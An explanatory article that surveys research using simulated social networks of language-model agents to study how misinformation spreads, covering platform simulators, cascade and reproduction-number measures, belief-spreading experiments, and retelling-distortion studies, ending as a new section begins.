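# Simulated social networks of LLM agents as a way to study how misinformation spreads

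## What a simulated social network of LLM agents is

A simulated social network of LLM agents is a computer program that imitates a platform such as X or Reddit, with language models in place of users. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue any passage it receives. Each account in the simulation is an LLM agent. The model receives a description of one user, some posts and a fixed list of possible actions, and selects one action. Researchers plant a false claim among the posts, run the program, and count the accounts that repeat the claim, dispute it or come to agree with it.

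Researchers use these simulations because misinformation is hard to study on real social networks. *LLM-Powered Agent-based Framework for Misinformation and Disinformation Research* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2023) names several obstacles. Outsiders rarely know for certain who ran an influence campaign or why, researchers cannot test countermeasures on a platform that belongs to someone else, and measuring how a falsehood affects beliefs requires human participants. A simulation removes all of these difficulties, but it contains no people. That matters more to researchers who use the agents as stand-ins for people than to those who want to know how populations of LLM agents themselves behave.

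Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, whether or not the person sharing it means to mislead. Disinformation is misinformation from a source that does mean to mislead. A troll account that invents a story about rigged voting machines is spreading disinformation, while a voter who reposts the story because they believe it is spreading misinformation. A rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it, and it may prove true. Researchers often use these terms more loosely, and *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* notes that they hardly agree on a single definition. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues use "disinformation" for both misinformation and disinformation. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, call any claim that spreads through Twitter a rumour, including claims that fact-checkers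 have already settled.

### What came before

The oldest models of spreading treat a population as a whole. The SIR model, which comes from epidemiology, divides people into susceptible (they have not yet caught the claim), infected (they are passing it on) and removed (they have stopped). Equations set how quickly people move from one group to the next. Agent-based models came later and represent each person separately, with rules for how that person behaves. In the independent cascade model, every new sharer has one chance, with a fixed probability of success, to get each follower to share. In the linear threshold model, an account shares once a large enough fraction of the accounts it follows have shared. Models of opinion usually represent each agent's view as a number and use an equation to adjust it after every encounter.

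Agents that follow fixed rules cannot read posts. If one false claim is more frightening or plausible than another, the researcher has to assign them different probabilities by hand, and represent a fact-check as another number. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) give this limitation as a main reason for using language models, which take the text of a post as input and write text in reply. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues add that fixed rules cannot produce responses that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

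*S3* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early simulation with LLM agents, built from real social media data on two controversies, one over gender discrimination and one over nuclear energy. A language model inferred each user's age, gender and occupation from posts and profiles, and the agents could forward a post, write a new one or stay inactive. The paper compared S3 with two older models on how closely each tracked the real number of people who had heard of an event over time. S3 did worse on nuclear energy, with a mean squared error of 0.103 against 0.075 for the independent cascade model and 0.081 for the linear threshold model. It did better on gender discrimination, with 0.051 against 0.074 and 0.065. The language model therefore did not consistently improve estimates of how many people hear of an event, but it did add posts that researchers could read, and attitudes and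 emotions that they could follow from step to step.

In 2023, Pastor-Galindo and colleagues proposed such a system to study disinformation, in which "red" agents would attack a simulated network and researchers would test defences against them. They did not run the framework itself, and their examples came from prompting GPT-4 by hand. In one example, a calm 40-year-old citizen and an angry teenager give their opinion of an election before and after reading a thread about voter fraud. The teenager begins to doubt the election result and the adult does not, but the prompt had already made the teenager angry and the adult thoughtful. A result that comes from the prompt's instructions rather than the agents' interaction is an instruction artefact, which is a possible problem in much of the later work.

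### One step of the simulation

A language model retains nothing between calls. Ordinary code turns it into an agent by building the prompt, processing the answer and storing the state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. In a simulated social network, the harness is in effect the platform. OASIS, a simulator of X and Reddit (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is a good example of the full loop.

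Time in OASIS advances in steps of three simulated minutes. Each agent has a probability of being active for each hour of the day, and at every step the program uses these probabilities to draw at random which agents are active. An agent modelled on a user who is usually online at night therefore posts mostly at night. The platform then picks a feed of a few posts for each active agent. In the version that imitates X, some posts come from accounts the agent follows, with the most-liked first. Others come from accounts it doesn't follow, and for these the program favours posts that match the agent's interests, newer posts, and posts by authors with many followers.

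The Reddit version ranks posts by a "hot score":

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀)/45,000

Here u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds and t₀ is a fixed starting date. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the net upvotes by ten adds one point to the score. Posting 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later also adds one point. A post with 100 net upvotes therefore ranks level with one that has 10 and was posted 12.5 hours later. A formula like this affects which claims spread by ranking posts before any agent reads them.

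Next, the program writes a prompt that contains a persona, a memory and the new posts, and ends with the permitted actions. In Chuang and colleagues' experiments, the persona gives a name, political leaning, age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation and initial opinion. The memory is also text, and Chuang and colleagues tried two forms of it. A cumulative memory adds every experience to the end of a list, while a reflective memory is a short summary that the model keeps rewriting. OASIS permits 21 actions, including liking, reposting, commenting, following, muting and doing nothing.

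The model returns an action and, in OASIS, a line of reasoning. The platform carries out the action by updating its database and records it in a log. A new post is added to the table of posts, for example, and a new follow changes which posts an agent will see. The next agent then acts on the updated platform, and the loop repeats for as many steps as the researcher's resources allow. The model doesn't change during a run, so whatever an agent "learns" is text that the harness feeds back to it.

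### Who can see whom

Follow links determine the routes a claim can take, and simulators arrange them in several ways. In a random network, every pair of accounts has the same chance of being linked, so most accounts have a similar number of links. A small-world network consists of tight clusters joined by a few long-distance links, so a claim may circulate inside one cluster for a while before it jumps to another. In a scale-free network, a few accounts have very many links and most have few.

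Real platforms look most like scale-free networks. *Social Contagion* (2012), a study of Digg and Twitter, attributes the wide range of cascade sizes on Twitter to the long tail of its follower graph. When a highly connected account shares a claim, it reaches many more people, but the chain of reposts does not get much longer. A random network has no such accounts, so a simulation that uses one will tend to miss the rare, very large outbreaks. Yang and colleagues generate a scale-free network by dividing accounts into core and ordinary users and giving each account a 0.2 probability of following core users who share its interests.

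Other designs use simpler networks or take their links from real platforms. Chuang and colleagues used ten agents with no lasting links. At each step, the program drew a random pair, one to write and one to read. Gao and colleagues used real follow links but kept only those between accounts in their sample, which left 25,656 links among 8,563 users, or about three per user, for the gender discrimination case. This restriction makes the audience of each post smaller than it was on the real platform.

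### Asking what an agent believes and watching what it shares

Researchers need different methods to measure belief and sharing. They measure belief by asking the agents. In the experiments of Chuang and colleagues, each agent reads a message and states its reaction in words, and a second language model converts the statement into a number from −2 (strong disagreement with the claim) to +2 (strong agreement). The average over all agents at the end shows which way the group leans, and the standard deviation shows how much the agents' beliefs vary.

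The wording of a claim strongly affects the opinions agents report. Over 15 topics with a known answer, agents who discussed the false version of a statement ended at an average of −1.33, a firm rejection, while those who discussed the true version ended at only +0.52. Both averages lean towards the truth, but the agents appear much surer in the first case. Asking agents for their opinions can also affect the experiment, because each agent's answer goes into its memory and becomes part of later prompts. Researchers could avoid this by questioning a copy of the agent and keeping the answer out of the original's memory.

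Sharing is easier to measure than belief because the platform logs every repost. But people share claims to mock or correct them, and believe many claims they never share, and an agent's prompt allows for both. A fact-check could lower belief without changing sharing, or the reverse, so a study that measures only one can't show the effect on the other.

### Measuring a cascade

A cascade is the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. If ten people independently post the same claim and nobody reposts it, there are ten cascades of size one. Vosoughi and colleagues describe each cascade by its size (the number of users in it), its depth (the longest chain of reposts from the original) and its maximum breadth (the largest number of users at any one depth). They also measure speed as the time a cascade takes to reach a given size or depth.

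Suppose that three accounts repost an original post and two more repost it from one of those three. The size is 6, the depth is 2 and the maximum breadth is 3. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of accounts in the tree, which is 1.93 here. It would be 1.67 if all five accounts had reposted directly from the original, as with a celebrity's announcement, and 2.33 if each had reposted from the one before in a single chain. Structural virality is therefore higher when a claim passes from person to person than when one account broadcasts it.

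In a simulation, the researcher can record whose post an agent was looking at when it reposted, which nobody outside the company can do on a real platform. Twitter's data credit every repost to the original author, so studies of people have to reconstruct who reposted from whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt over 40,000 of the cascades from the 2018 study under nine sets of assumptions, some giving more weight to recent posters and others to popular ones. For cascades of about 100 users or more, the reconstructions shared less than a fifth of their links with the original version. Depth, breadth and structural virality differed significantly between methods in 122 of 135 comparisons. If a simulation fails to match the published depth of human cascades, the mismatch may therefore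 come from the assumptions used to reconstruct them. Cascade size doesn't have this problem, because counting users doesn't require guessing who reposted from whom.

### The reproduction number

Whether a claim spreads at all depends mostly on one quantity. Let k be the number of followers who see a post and p the chance that each of them reshares it. The average number of new sharers that each sharer produces is then

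R = k × p

and epidemiologists call it the reproduction number. One original poster leads on average to R sharers in the first round, R² in the second, R³ in the third, and so on. Below R = 1 the rounds shrink, and the expected total, the original poster included, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). Above 1 the sum has no limit and the claim can keep growing until it runs out of new people.

If 20 agents see each share (k = 20) and each viewer reshares with probability 0.04, each share leads to an average of 0.8 new shares (R = 0.8), and the claim ends with 5 sharers on average. If the probability is 0.06, R is 1.2 and the claim can spread across the network.

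| Chance of resharing (p) | R, with k = 20 | Expected total of sharers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.045 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.049 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 0.06 | 1.2 | no limit until the network fills up |

The difference between 0.04 and 0.06 is two reshares in every hundred views. Agents that reshare that much too often or too rarely can reverse the outcome of a whole simulation, even if each decision looks lifelike. S3 got 66 to 70 per cent of its predictions about individual users right, but such accuracy does not help much here, because R depends on the overall rate of sharing, which a model can get wrong even when it predicts individuals fairly well.

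Chance also affects whether a claim spreads. Even at R = 1.2, there is a 29 per cent probability that none of the first 20 viewers reshares it, and about two claims in three eventually die out. A single run in which a rumour dies out is therefore weak evidence, so researchers have to repeat runs many times.

On Twitter, p is far smaller than in this example. *Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (2022) reports that, on average, 0.27 per cent of a user's followers retweet a post. That figure includes followers who never saw the post, but at face value, a sharer needs about 370 followers to reach R = 1. In a simulated network with three links per account, agents would have to reshare a third of what they see to reach R = 1. A small simulation therefore cannot match both the human rate of sharing and the human rate of growth unless hubs account for most of the spread.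 The formula also assumes that every exposure has the same effect as the first. *Social Contagion* found that sharing on Digg departs from the independent cascade model in a way that keeps outbreaks much smaller than the model predicts.

### The human yardstick

People who build these simulations most want to reproduce the finding by Vosoughi and colleagues that false claims on Twitter spread further than true ones by every measure. The study covered about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, spread by some 3 million people. Six fact-checking organisations had ruled on the claims and agreed with one another in 95 to 98 per cent of cases. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

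The accounts did not explain this, since those who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and were less active. After controlling for such traits of the original poster, the team found that falsehoods were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted. In the example above, a true claim with p = 0.04 would stop at about five sharers, while a false one, with p 70 per cent higher at 0.068, would have an R of 1.36. The team removed bots before the analysis, and the result held when they put the bots back, so the benchmark reflects human behaviour. Because fact-checkers might pick unusual rumours, the team also had three students judge 13,240 further cascades that no fact-checker had checked, and found a nearly identical pattern.

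In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) showed that "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" is closer to one finding than four. Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader simply because they are large. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in structure almost entirely disappeared. The method can still detect differences where they exist, since videos, images, news and petitions spread in differently shaped cascades even after the same correction. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander gives the example of two stories, one true and one false, that have each reached 100 people. The false story was more likely to reach that many, but it spread to them in the same way as the true one.

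*What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, a set of lecture slides by Juul, compares simulated epidemics that differ only in the reproduction number R. An infection tree of four accounts always involves three infections and four recoveries. A higher R makes large trees more common but doesn't affect the order of those events, which determines the shape of a tree of a given size. In the Twitter data, true and false claims appear to spread by the same rules with a different R.

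That conclusion may be slightly too strong. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) analyses individual retweets instead of whole cascades and finds a difference after controlling for cascade size. False rumours drew more retweets than true ones, and the gap was larger deeper in the cascade and shrank as the rumour aged.

Researchers should therefore compare simulated and real cascades by size first. Depth and breadth are worth reporting only for cascades of equal size, because otherwise a simulator's success in matching size is counted several times. The whole range of sizes matters too. In the same Twitter data, only 4 per cent of cascades reached 25 users, according to *A Kernel of Truth* (2020), so a simulation in which most planted claims spread widely does not resemble Twitter. The data also reflect how Twitter worked at the time. As DeVerna and colleagues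 point out, Twitter made its algorithmic feed the default for all users only in 2016, near the end of the period, whereas a simulator like OASIS gives its agents recommended posts from strangers throughout.

### Stand-ins for people, or a population of their own

*SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a general tool for building social simulations, intended for testing hypotheses about social science questions and about the behaviour of LLM agents. Many papers move just as easily between these two aims, but the same observation can be a failure for one and a discovery for the other. For example, Yang and colleagues report that their agents in OASIS follow the herd more readily than people do. That is an error if the simulation is used to predict human behaviour, but a result if it is used to study what happens when thousands of LLM agents share a platform. The same applies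 to Chuang and colleagues' finding that agents drift towards the accurate answer whatever persona they play.

Agents that stand in for people need to be validated against data on real people or platforms. Because R depends on how often agents share, the validation has to include sharing rates, and it has to separate true claims from false ones. It should use events that were not used to build the simulation, preferably ones too recent to be in the model's training data, because otherwise a good match may reflect memorization. A simulation should also outperform older rule-based models in some respect. On the spread of information, S3 did so for only one of its two topics.

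When a study is about the agents themselves, they don't need to resemble people, but the study does need evidence that the outcome came from their interaction and not from the prompt. Chuang and colleagues told some agents that they "will only believe information that supports your beliefs", and the spread of final opinions on false statements doubled, from 0.60 to 1.24. This would be worthless as a finding about agents in general, because the instruction all but dictates it. The remedy is a control run, and the same study includes one in which the agents keep their personas but never interact. Any result that also appears in that run was not caused by the network.

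In this second use, a result also depends on the particular software tested. Chuang and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-3.5, with checks on GPT-4 and Vicuna. To learn whether the result holds for the agents people deploy today, someone would have to repeat the experiment with current models and with the memory, tools and instructions those agents have.

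## Experiments that plant a false claim and track who believes it

In the basic experiment, a researcher gives a false claim to one or a few agents, lets the agents exchange messages for a fixed period, and repeatedly asks each one whether it believes the claim. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *From Skepticism to Acceptance*, ran an early version in which agents met at random. Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, placed the agents in fixed friendship networks. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked whether a single agent's answers can predict what a thousand connected agents will do. They measured sharing rather than belief and used contested political opinions instead of false claims, so their results apply to misinformation only indirectly.

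| | Liu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Baumann and Starnini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B |
| Agents | 30 (inferred from the results) | 100, or 168 in one network | 1,000 |
| Length of a run | 15 days | 500 turns, one agent per turn | until nobody new shares |
| Repeated runs | none reported | none reported | 100 per post, network and number of starting agents |
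| Measure | belief: 1 or 0 | belief: True or False | resharing: YES or NO |

### What the agents read and how they answer

Liu and colleagues give each agent a name, an age, a level of education and personality traits. One agent believes the claim at the start. Every day, each agent hears the opinions of several others drawn at random. The model then summarises the day's conversations, merges the summary into a long-term memory, and writes a tweet with the agent's updated opinion, its reasons and a 1 for belief or a 0 for disbelief. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of agents, but they define the "infection rate" as the final number of believers divided by the number of days. The rate was 2.000 for a claim that everyone came to believe, which is consistent with 30 agents over 15 days.

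An agent counts as susceptible if it has never believed the claim, infected if it believes it now, and recovered if it used to believe it. Recovered agents can be convinced again, which the SIR model does not allow. If the susceptible and recovered agents are treated as one group, the result is the simpler SIS model, in which the number of believers I changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI − γI

Here S is the number of agents who do not believe the claim, β is the rate at which believers convert them, and γ is the rate at which believers give the claim up. For N agents, the reproduction number is βN/γ. Liu and colleagues fitted this equation to their results and took the close match as evidence that the simulation is accurate. That is weak evidence, because the equation has two adjustable parameters and can fit many curves that rise and level off. The data also came from the agents, so a good fit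 doesn't show whether people behave the same way.

The spread also depended on the software around the model. When the team removed the long-term memory, one day's conversations were not enough to change the agents' opinions. When they removed the short-term memory instead, the diversity of opinions fell by a quarter.

In Hu and colleagues' simulation, the program selected one agent at each turn. The model read that agent's post history, wrote a new post for its friends to see, and marked each of four rumours True or False. The rumours were that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu is not dead, that someone has found a living dinosaur in Yellowstone National Park, that real people operate large language models, and that three ales a day can heal cancer. The main result for each rumour is the highest percentage of agents "affected" at any point in the run. This peak can be higher than the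 final percentage because some agents accepted a rumour and later rejected it.

The prompt lists all four rumours every time, which is a problem for this measure because an agent can mark a rumour True without hearing it from another agent. The prompt also includes a sample answer in which a user excitedly repeats the news that Donald Trump will be president of Greece and then marks it True. A run with the same list but no planted posts would show how many agents accept the rumours without any spread, but the paper does not report one. The instructions also require the True or False answer to agree with the agent's post, so belief and sharing are not measured independently.

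Baumann and Starnini used a much shorter prompt. It describes the agent as a social media user who "tries to maximize engagement", shows it one post, and gives the number of accounts it follows that support the post, meaning they have shared it. The model answers YES or NO to resharing. The agents have no memory and never read what anyone thinks of the post. The program asks an agent again only when more of its contacts have shared.

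### Credulous and sceptical personas

Both studies of belief found that persona has a large effect. Liu and colleagues compared agents high in agreeableness and neuroticism with agents low in both. Earlier research on people had linked these traits to believing rumours. At the end, 26 of the 30 agents high in both traits believed the claim, compared with 14 of the 30 low in both. Hu and colleagues gave each agent one of four levels of willingness to accept rumours. Rumours spread furthest when all the agents were highly receptive and least when all were highly resistant.

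These results largely reflect the agents' instructions. According to its prompt, an agent at the highest level in the second study "will easily accept any rumors, even if there are doubts or criticisms". The traits in the first study are less direct, but one sceptical agent's persona includes the word "distrust". Both experiments confirm that the models follow such descriptions, but they can't show that agreeable people are more easily misled, because the researchers supplied that link.

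Persona details other than gullibility seem to have mattered less. Liu and colleagues found that the agents that kept believing despite official denials varied in age and education, but were often highly agreeable. This pattern comes from only a handful of agents, and nobody varied age or education separately. The effect of personas on a community's resistance to misinformation may also depend on prior beliefs and the reliability of the source, as it did in earlier work cited in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026).

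### The claim itself

In all three studies, some claims or posts spread much more easily than others. Liu and colleagues tested six topics and found that political fake news spread fastest, as Vosoughi and colleagues had found on Twitter. By the end, all 30 agents believed the political claim, while 13 believed the science claim and another 5 had believed it but changed their minds. In the fitted equation, β was twice as large for politics and γ was one tenth as large, so the reproduction number was about 20 times higher.

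The difference may have little to do with politics. The political claim was a plausible point of constitutional law, that the 14th Amendment to the US Constitution expressly requires a criminal conviction for insurrection before a candidate can be disqualified. The science claim, that hurricanes have crossed the equator since 2003, contradicts basic meteorology. Because the experiment used only one claim per topic, it cannot separate the effect of the topic from how believable the claim was to GPT-3.5.

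In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the dinosaur rumour spread most easily. Most agents dismissed the rumours about history and engineering, while fewer dismissed those about nature and health. The paper suggests that the model knows less about nature and health, but adds that nobody outside OpenAI can check this. GPT-4o-mini probably knows enough about dinosaurs to doubt the story. The rumour may instead have spread because it presents the dinosaur as a new discovery, which a model can't rule out from its training data, whereas Ceaușescu's death is a recorded fact. The ranking of topics also differed between the two studies, since a claim about the natural world did poorly with GPT-3.5 and a different one did best with GPT-4o-mini.

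Baumann and Starnini found large differences in how readily agents shared even two posts on the same subject. At most numbers of contacts, agents needed to see more of them share "Migration must be stopped." than "Migration must be limited." before they were likely to share it too. The content mattered most when agents had few contacts. If one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared a post supporting a universal right to own a gun, the agent shared it with probability 0.82, compared with at most 0.23 for each of the other three posts. Among agents with many contacts, the four posts performed alike.

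The effect of content therefore recurs across three models and three prompts, but it depends more on the particular claim and its wording than on the topic. Comparing topics would require many claims on each, matched for plausibility. Using the agents as stand-ins for people would also require evidence that people find the same claims plausible.

### Official denials

For the political claim, Liu and colleagues also added an official spokesperson, an agent that sends everyone a formal refutation on chosen days. A denial on the first day kept many agents from believing the claim at first, but some went back to believing it later, which the researchers attribute to forgetting. A denial on the seventh day produced a slower and more lasting decline in belief, but most of the spread had already happened by then. Daily denials worked no better than denials every three days, so the researchers recommend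 correcting early and at intervals.

Denials only slightly reduced the number of agents who believed the claim at the end, from all 30 without a spokesperson to 28 with a single denial and 27 with repeated denials. They did more to delay belief, but even that effect is uncertain. The paper appears to report two runs of the political claim without a spokesperson. On the paper's own time scale, half the agents believed the claim by 0.033 in one run and 0.067 in the other, compared with 0.100 with a single denial. The two apparently identical runs therefore differed by about as much as the slower one differed from the run with a denial. Only repeated runs could distinguish a small effect of the denial from chance.

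### The shape of the network

Hu and colleagues compared three artificial networks of 100 agents with a real Facebook network of 168. Rumours spread furthest in the small-world network, where the most successful reached 50 per cent of the agents. They spread less in the random and scale-free networks and in the Facebook network, which was dense and tightly clustered. The paper's explanation is that agents with many friends see more varied information and that members of a cluster resist a rumour together.

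However, the networks differed in several ways at once. The small-world network had 200 links, about half as many as the random network (396) and the scale-free one (390), so its agents had 4 friends on average instead of about 8. Agents in the Facebook network had almost 20. The number of friends could therefore explain the result, rather than how the links are arranged. Every run also lasted 500 turns, so each agent got 5 turns on average in a network of 100 but only 3 in the Facebook network. If the program selects agents at random, about 5 per cent of the Facebook agents never get a turn, so they can't mark a rumour True.

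Part of the network effect may also come from the persona instructions. At one level of willingness, agents are told to accept new information unless there is "significant controversy or criticism". An agent with 20 friends reads more posts than one with 4, so it is more likely to come across criticism and, under this rule, to reject the rumour. At another level, agents are told to accept rumours that appear often.

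In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, posts usually spread more easily when agents had more links. They used random networks with an average of 2 or 5 links per agent, and scale-free networks with an average of about 6. For three of the four posts, a smaller fraction of agents could start a cascade that reached at least half the population in the denser random network than in the sparse one. The gun post took off more easily in the sparse network. Cascades generally started more easily in the scale-free network than in the random network of similar density. Hu and colleagues had found no such advantage for the scale-free network.

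The two simulations may disagree because their agents receive different information. In one, extra friends can bring an agent counterarguments, while in the other they change only the count of supporters. Both studies support the general claim that the network affects spread, but they don't support a rule about which network is most vulnerable, because the answer changes with the prompt and, for the gun post, with the content.

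### Where the claim starts

The choice of the first agents has a more consistent effect. Hu and colleagues varied two settings separately on the scale-free network. A rumour started either with random agents or with those that had the most friends, and the program selected agents to post either at random or in proportion to their number of friends. All four rumours spread widely when they started with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often. When the rumours started with random agents but popular agents still posted more, the dinosaur rumour reached nearly all the agents, who largely ignored the others. When both settings were random, every rumour had a limited effect.

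The paper's headline range, from no spread to 83 per cent of agents, combines different experiments. The network comparison peaked at 50 per cent, so the 83 per cent must come from the tests of starting position and activity or the tests of persona, but it is unclear from the text which. The 83 per cent figure is a maximum over several settings and four rumours, so it does not show how far a typical rumour spreads.

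*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect with a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents first formed their own network, which the researchers then froze for five rounds of communication. False content that started with central agents spread faster and affected a larger fraction of the network, while false content from the edge often stayed contained. True evidence also spread better from the centre, so the advantage of a central position was not specific to false content.

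The result is unsurprising because well-connected accounts reach more agents, and simulations with fixed rules would produce it too. It is therefore more likely than the other effects to hold for new models, but it shows little about how LLM agents differ from simpler ones.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent's answers

If the outcome depends on the claim, the network and the starting point, a researcher might have to run a full simulation for every combination. Baumann and Starnini tested a shortcut in which they questioned one agent at a time, recorded how its response changed with the number of contacts who had shared the claim, and used those responses to calculate the outcome for a whole network.

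Threshold models fix in advance the fraction, or in some versions the number, of an account's contacts that must share a post before the account does. The researchers instead measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of the k accounts it follows have shared it. They queried the model 200 times for each pair of m and k, with k up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

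Neither simple rule held. When an agent saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post, its probability of sharing it was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The table shows the point at which an agent became more likely than not to share. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Contacts | Fraction needed | Number needed |
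|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | about 12–18 |

As the number of contacts grows, the fraction needed falls but the number needed rises, so a threshold set as a fixed fraction or a fixed number will be wrong for many agents.

The next step is to turn single answers into the behaviour of an agent over a whole cascade. The program asks an agent again whenever another contact shares, so the agent has several chances to say yes. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is one minus the probability that it refused every time:

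F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent that has not yet shared the claim shares it with probability 0.1 after one contact has shared it, 0.2 after two and 0.5 after three. The probability that the agent has shared it by the end of the third step is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64, which is higher than any of the three separate probabilities.

The researchers then used a mean-field calculation, which replaces the particular neighbours of each agent with average ones. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared, and ρ₀ the fraction of agents that share at the start. Then

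q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) × Σ qₖ A(k, q)

where qₖ is the probability that the link leads to an agent with k contacts, and A(k, q) is the probability that such an agent shares if each of its other contacts has shared with probability q. F supplies the values for A. The calculation starts with q = 0 and feeds each new value of q back into the right-hand side until it stops changing. The final q gives the size of the cascade, with no further queries to the model.

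This calculation closely reproduced most of the full simulations, including the starting fraction at which a small cascade became a large one. In the sparse random network, for example, it reproduced the gun post's spread from 1.6 per cent of agents to about 73 per cent.

Predictions that ignored the number of contacts did much worse. The researchers averaged the measured responses into a single curve based only on the fraction of contacts that had shared. In the scale-free network, this curve's predictions of final cascade size were wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post. It predicted that a tiny group of starting agents would set off a large cascade, whereas predictions from the full set of responses required a starting group of between 4 and 13 per cent of the population. Agents with at least 10 contacts made up 11 per cent of this network but carried 94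 per cent of the weight in the average, and those agents would share after a smaller fraction of their contacts had done so. For the gun post in the sparse network, the averaged curve made the opposite error and failed to predict the large cascade.

Predictions also failed when the researchers applied the response curve of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. The curve predicted large cascades in every network from the smallest starting group when exposure was measured as a fraction of contacts, but almost no spread when it was measured as a number of contacts. A single curve is exact only if every agent has the same number of contacts. When the researchers rewired such a network to make the number of contacts vary more between agents, keeping the average at 7, the error grew from zero to between 17 and 30 percentage points.

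The full method succeeds partly because of the study's design, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Their agents' decisions depend only on the post, m and k, so measuring those responses completely should predict the cascade. Even so, a post about defunding the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. Agents with memories would be harder to predict, because one decision would affect the next and the formula for F would no longer apply. The study also used only one small model and one prompt, whose instruction to maximise engagement may make agents more responsive to what is popular.

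Some evidence suggests that agents respond to their neighbours in a similar way when researchers measure belief. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* describes an earlier experiment in which agents changed their beliefs along an S-shaped curve as the number of neighbours who disagreed with them grew. The curve resembles a soft threshold, but the experiment did not test how it varies with the claim's credibility or its source's expertise.

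The evidence on thresholds in people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which the fraction of contacts who had to adopt something before a user did, did not appear to depend on how many contacts the user had. On Twitter, well-connected users are less likely to share any given message, because many messages compete for their attention. The simulated agents see one post at a time, so posts don't compete for their attention.

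## Experiments on how a claim changes as agents retell it

In the experiments described so far, researchers count how many agents believe or share a fixed claim. *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures* (2024) uses the same approach. Each agent reads a news story with a friend's comments, answers Yes or No to sharing it, and passes it on unchanged if the answer is Yes. This design measures spread, the number of agents a claim reaches, but not distortion, the change in what the claim says. Distortion can't be inferred from spread, because a claim can reach every agent unchanged or become false after reaching only a few.

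Distortion can turn a true report into misinformation even if nobody means to mislead. It can also make misinformation harder to detect. Chong, Tang and Tung (2025), in *MPCG*, had language models rewrite claims over several rounds in the voices of different personas. Commonly used misinformation detectors then scored up to 49.7 per cent lower.

In most experiments on distortion, one agent rewrites a text, the next agent rewrites that version without seeing the original, and so on, as in the children's game of telephone. On real platforms, users have the easier option of reposting, which copies the text exactly, so a claim changes only when somebody writes a new post about it. Experiments that make every agent rewrite the text therefore show how distortion builds up when agents retell a claim, but not how often they would choose to retell it instead of reposting it.

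### Scoring a retelling with questions

*Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (Maurya, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reports telephone games in which GPT-4o played 21 personas, such as a medical expert, a young parent and a sensationalist news agency. The games used ten news articles, most of them 100 to 200 words long. For each combination of persona and article, a chain of 30 agents with the same persona rewrote the article one after another, for a total of 210 chains and 6,300 rewrites.

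A separate auditor model (GPT-4o-mini) also read every rewrite and answered the same ten yes/no questions about the article. The error index of a rewrite is the number of those ten answers that differ from the reference answers. Maurya and colleagues average the index over the chain and call an average of up to 1 "factual error", above 1 and up to 3 "lie", and above 3 "propaganda". The last two names imply an intention to deceive, which the questions cannot measure.

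An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose the original report reads: "In a trial of 40 adults, a nasal spray may have shortened colds by about a day, but larger trials are needed." The auditor asks five questions, and the answer to each is yes for the original:

- A. Does the text link the spray to shorter colds?
- B. Does it give the difference as about a day?
- C. Does it say that 40 adults took part?
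- D. Does it present the effect as uncertain?
- E. Does it say that larger trials are needed?

| Invented retelling | Answers that are now no | Error index (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "A nasal spray may have shortened colds by about a day in a trial of 40 adults." | E | 1 |
| 2. "A nasal spray may have shortened colds by about a day in a trial." | C, E | 2 |
| 3. "A nasal spray shortens colds by about a day." | C, D, E | 3 |

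The average over the chain is 2. The index rises by one at every step, although the first two retellings are only incomplete and the third, which drops the word "may", is the only misleading one. Without question D, the index would not have changed at the third step. The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions, and an omitted fact raises it as much as a falsified one.

### Which personas and articles lose the most

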